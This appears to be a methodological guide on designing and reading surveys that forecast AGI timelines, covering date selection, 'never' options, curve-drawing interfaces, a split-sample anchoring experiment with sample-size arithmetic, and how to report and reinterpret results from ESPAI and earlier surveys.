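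Three dates are too few to show the shape of a curve, and a long list tires people and gives them more chances to contradict themselves. Five is a sensible number. The dates should be close together at first and further apart later, because a two-year difference matters much more to someone who expects AGI in 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2070. If most people in a pilot give less than a 50% chance for the last date, the survey needs a later one. A survey should also use the same dates for every event, unlike the ESPAI, whose HLMI and FAOL questions use different ones.

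Surveys also need to ask about "never" explicitly. Dreksler and colleagues gave the fixed-probabilities group a text box for each year but no way to say "never". They later excluded every answer of 9999 or above, so that part of the results leaves out anyone who typed a huge number to mean "never".

But they also asked everyone how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience. This was useful because the chance given for 2100 doesn't show how much of the remaining probability is for later dates and how much is for "never". The researchers gave an average chance of 61% that such AI would exist in 2100 and 29% that it never would, leaving only about 10% for later dates. For the public, the averages were 58% and 37%, leaving about 5%.

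### Showing people their curve

ESPAI respondents type numbers into boxes and, as Adamczewski points out, never see the curve that analysts later fit to those numbers. Experts get more help in a traditional one-to-one elicitation, where a facilitator asks the questions and a statistician trains the expert in probability and gives feedback (*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, 2026).

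Software can provide some of this feedback. A free web tool hosted by the University of Nottingham shows the fitted curve. Ought's *Introducing Elicit* presented a tool that turned a forecaster's stated beliefs into a curve, filled in the gaps and submitted the result to Metaculus. It could also mix in the Metaculus community's forecast. That may help a forecaster who wants to be right, but a survey is meant to record what each person thinks, and other people's forecasts are an obvious anchor.

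Fairly good evidence supports asking respondents to draw curves. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled the information each participant saw, so they knew the correct answers. Averages and ranges were more accurate when the researchers calculated them from whole distributions participants entered on a graphical display than when participants gave them directly.

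The choice of tool affects the answers, though. Crosetto and de Haan, in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, had 372 people copy shapes against the clock with one of four tools. People did best overall when they could draw a line by clicking and dragging points. An imitation of Metaculus's tool, which starts with a bell-shaped curve and has three handles, was the most frustrating. When participants then forecast the temperature in New York, about 20% of those with this tool never touched the curve, compared with 3% of those who could click and drag. In an AI survey, the designers' starting curve would be recorded as those people's forecast, so a blank chart is safer.

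Hu and Simmons (2024) ran ten experiments with 14,553 participants and found that sliders gave less accurate distributions than Distribution Builder, a tool in which people add small units of probability to each range. A survey that asks people to spread their probability over several periods would therefore probably do better without sliders.

An inflation survey described in *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* asked people for the lowest and highest inflation they thought possible, then let them shape a curve between the two. This method wouldn't work well for AGI, because people who think it may never arrive have no latest possible date to give.

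Asking people for a whole distribution probably won't make them less overconfident, even though Haran, Moore and Morewedge found that it led to wider ranges. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) suspected that people put some probability in every interval only because the task seemed to require it, so they measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then gave a probability for each of eight ranges of points, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. Finally, everyone said how likely their prediction was to be within five points. Across ten such experiments, giving a distribution sometimes made no difference but usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

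For AI surveys, the simplest option is to let people answer, show them their answers plotted and joined by straight lines, and then let them make changes. The team should save both the original and the revised answers. People who see that their curve reaches 50% in 2090 may realise they didn't mean that, but it is not known whether this would narrow the gap between the two forms.

### Contradictions and second thoughts

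Researchers usually delete contradictory answers after a survey closes, but the survey page can catch them earlier. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021), participants divided 100% among four price ranges, and the page checked the total before they could continue. A timeline survey could similarly warn people who give a lower probability by 2045 than by 2035. This keeps people who mistyped or misread the question, but others may change whichever number is easiest to change. The warning shouldn't specify which answer to correct, and the team should keep the original answers.

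Another possible remedy is to ask people to "consider the opposite" by thinking of reasons their answer might be wrong. In the studies that Hu and Simmons review, such instructions reduced overconfidence and made people less likely to read evidence as supporting what they already believed. Those studies weren't specifically about anchoring, so they don't show that the instructions would cancel the effect of a named year. For a timeline question, respondents should give one reason why AGI might come much earlier than they think and one reason why it might come much later, since giving only one could shift their answers. Giving reasons also takes time, so a team should try the instruction on a random half of respondents before using it with everyone.

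### A model question

This version is for a survey in early 2027. Each respondent sees the same definition, then only one of the two forms.

> AGI exists once one or more AI systems can, without human help, do every task that people are paid to do on a computer, at least as well as an experienced professional and at no greater cost. Count it from the day it first exists, even if nobody outside the developer can use it. Allow for anything that might speed up, delay or stop AI development, including wars, laws and economic crises. [Form A] How likely is it that AGI will have existed on or before 31 December of each of these years: 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2075? You may use decimals. [Form B] By the end of which year will the chance that AGI has existed reach 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%? Give any year, past or future, or tick "it will never reach this level". [Both forms] How likely is it that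 AGI will never exist?

"One or more AI systems" allows for teams of agents. Limiting the tasks to computer work keeps progress in robotics from affecting the answer. The next two phrases set the standard of performance and the price. The drawback is that this event is narrower than HLMI, so the results aren't directly comparable with the ESPAI's. A team that wants to extend the ESPAI's series should copy its definition and conditions word for word.

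Dating AGI from when it first exists separates capability from use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is integrated into widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. However, outsiders may not know when AGI first exists, which makes forecasts of that date harder to score.

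The sentence about wars and laws makes the forecast unconditional, so readers don't have to adjust it for the chance of a disruption. A team interested in what is technically possible can ask a second question that assumes undisrupted progress, as the ESPAI does for HLMI.

If a question asks whether a system "will have existed on or before" a given year, the chance can't be lower for a later year. Dreksler and colleagues instead asked how likely it was that a system with subjective experience "will exist in 2034" and "will exist in 2100". Someone who expected governments to ban such systems after they appeared could consistently give a lower answer for 2100. The team excluded all falling answers as incoherent, so it may have removed a few people who had understood the question.

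The five dates are 2, 4, 9, 19 and 49 years after the end of 2026, so each is at least twice as far away as the one before. Decimals let people give chances below 1%. Form B accepts past years for people who think AGI already exists, and its "never" box is for people who think the chance of AGI will never reach 90%. The last question measures doubt that AGI will ever arrive in the same way for both groups.

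The question should come before any questions about particular occupations, because those might affect the answers. It also needs testing. AI Impacts has trial respondents say aloud, as they take the survey, what they think each question means and how they arrive at an answer. A handful of such interviews might show, for example, that people overlook the instruction to count unreleased systems.

### An experiment on the companion years

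A split-sample experiment could show whether the other years in a question change the answer for a given year. Two randomly assigned groups would get the same definition and the same question about the end of 2035. One group would also see 2030 and 2045, and the other would see 2055 and 2075. If the other years make no difference, the average answer for 2035 should be about the same in both groups. If people judge a year by its place in the list, the first group's average should be higher, because 2035 is the middle year in its list but the earliest in the second group's.

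The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the smallest difference the experiment should be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if there is one.

A difference of 10 points is worth detecting. If the yearly chance is constant from the end of 2026, changing the answer for 2035 from 30% to 20% moves the 50% date from 2044 to 2054. The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues are the best available guide to σ, since their question about 2034 was also about an AI milestone roughly a decade away. Their standard deviation was 31.7 points, so

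n = 2 × 7.84 × 31.7² ÷ 10² ≈ 158.

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 631 |
| 10 points | 158 |
| 15 points | 71 |
| 20 points | 40 |

The experiment would need 316 people, in two groups of 158. Dreksler and colleagues got usable responses from 6.2% of the researchers who received their invitation, and paid each respondent about $50. At those rates, the experiment would take about 5,100 delivered invitations and $15,800 in payments. Answers about AGI may be more or less spread out than answers about subjective experience, so the team should check the standard deviation in a pilot.

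If the two averages were identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 points, which would rule out a large effect but not a small one. If the averages differed, the experiment wouldn't show which was closer to the truth.

The ESPAI could run a version of this without recruiting more people. About 850 people answered the fixed-years question about HLMI in 2023. Half of a similar group could be asked about the usual 10, 20 and 40 years, which would keep their answers comparable with earlier rounds. The other half could be asked about 20, 50 and 100 years. Both halves would then give an answer for 20 years. With 425 people in each half and the same standard deviation, the survey could detect a difference of about 6 points between those answers.

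The survey could also include two more groups, one shown only 2035 and the other only 2055. Their answers would show how far AI researchers neglect the horizon when they have no other year to compare it with.

### What to publish

A survey report should first give the raw answers, separately for each form, with the exact wording and the number of people who answered. Along with medians, it should include averages and a few percentiles so that readers can check the analysts' curves and see how many people answered 0%, 100% or "never".

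The results should also show how much respondents disagree. Adamczewski recommends shading the area that contains the middle half of individual curves, because a band containing 95% of them would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski's pooled results for HLMI and FAOL give a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, dates that Adamczewski says can be rounded to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything of value. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

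Any summary should give at least two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates. It should also mark dates after the last named year, for example with a dashed line on a chart and a note beside the number. The 2023 ESPAI's date for FAOL, 2116, would need such a mark because no fixed-years question went beyond 2073.

Open data and code let others try different curves and weights. According to Adamczewski, earlier ESPAI analyses depended on running sections of code by hand in an order that nobody had written down. Adamczewski replaced them with a tested public codebase that includes the data. Dreksler and colleagues, however, are withholding demographic and professional details to protect the privacy of the researchers who took part, so other people won't be able to check how answers varied with background.

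Survey analysts disagree about whether to publish one combined headline date. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember a single number whatever the report does, and that if it gives several, they will pick the one that suits them. On this view, it is better for analysts to choose how to combine the results, as long as the separate results are also available. Opponents argue that when answers depend so heavily on wording, there is no single expert opinion to report, and an average falsely suggests one.

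Both sides have a point, and a slightly longer headline can address both. For HLMI in the 2023 survey, it could be "2047, or 2040 to 2057 depending on how the question was asked." This gives journalists one date to quote, with the warning beside it. The format suits two forms of one question, but events with different definitions should have separate headlines because combining them would be misleading. The team should also choose the weights before seeing the answers.

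### Reading an older survey

Few existing surveys follow all these rules, but most are still informative. The first step is to check in the questionnaire whether respondents named the year themselves. If they did, a reader can join the published points on the curve with straight lines to estimate the chance for years in between. Müller and Bostrom's medians were 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, which gives about 67% by 2055, though the only firm conclusion is that the figure lies between 50% and 90%.

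An old forecast also needs updating for the time that has passed. On the same straight lines, the chance of HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's sense by the end of 2026 is about 19%. If it hasn't arrived by then, someone who still held the 2013 view would put the chance by 2055 at about 59%, down from 67%.

Leaving out people who answered "never", as Müller and Bostrom did, sometimes makes little difference. With those people included, the median 50% date would be the answer 52% of the way up the list of named years instead of halfway, so it would hardly change. The median 90% date would be about 60% of the way up, and working out how much later than 2075 that is would require the raw answers.

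Dates from a survey that used only one form can't be reliably converted to the other. A rough range is possible for AI researchers' forecasts about human work, because dates from the fixed-years form have been between 1.4 and 2 times as far away as dates from the other form. If researchers named a date 20 years away, a fixed-years question might have produced one 28 to 40 years away. This range shouldn't be applied to other events or groups.

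If an analyst worked out a date from answers about named years, and that date is later than the last year named in the question, it is safer to quote the answer for the last named year. If only a news report survives, with a single date and no question wording, the date shows roughly what somebody once expected, but not whether opinion has changed since.
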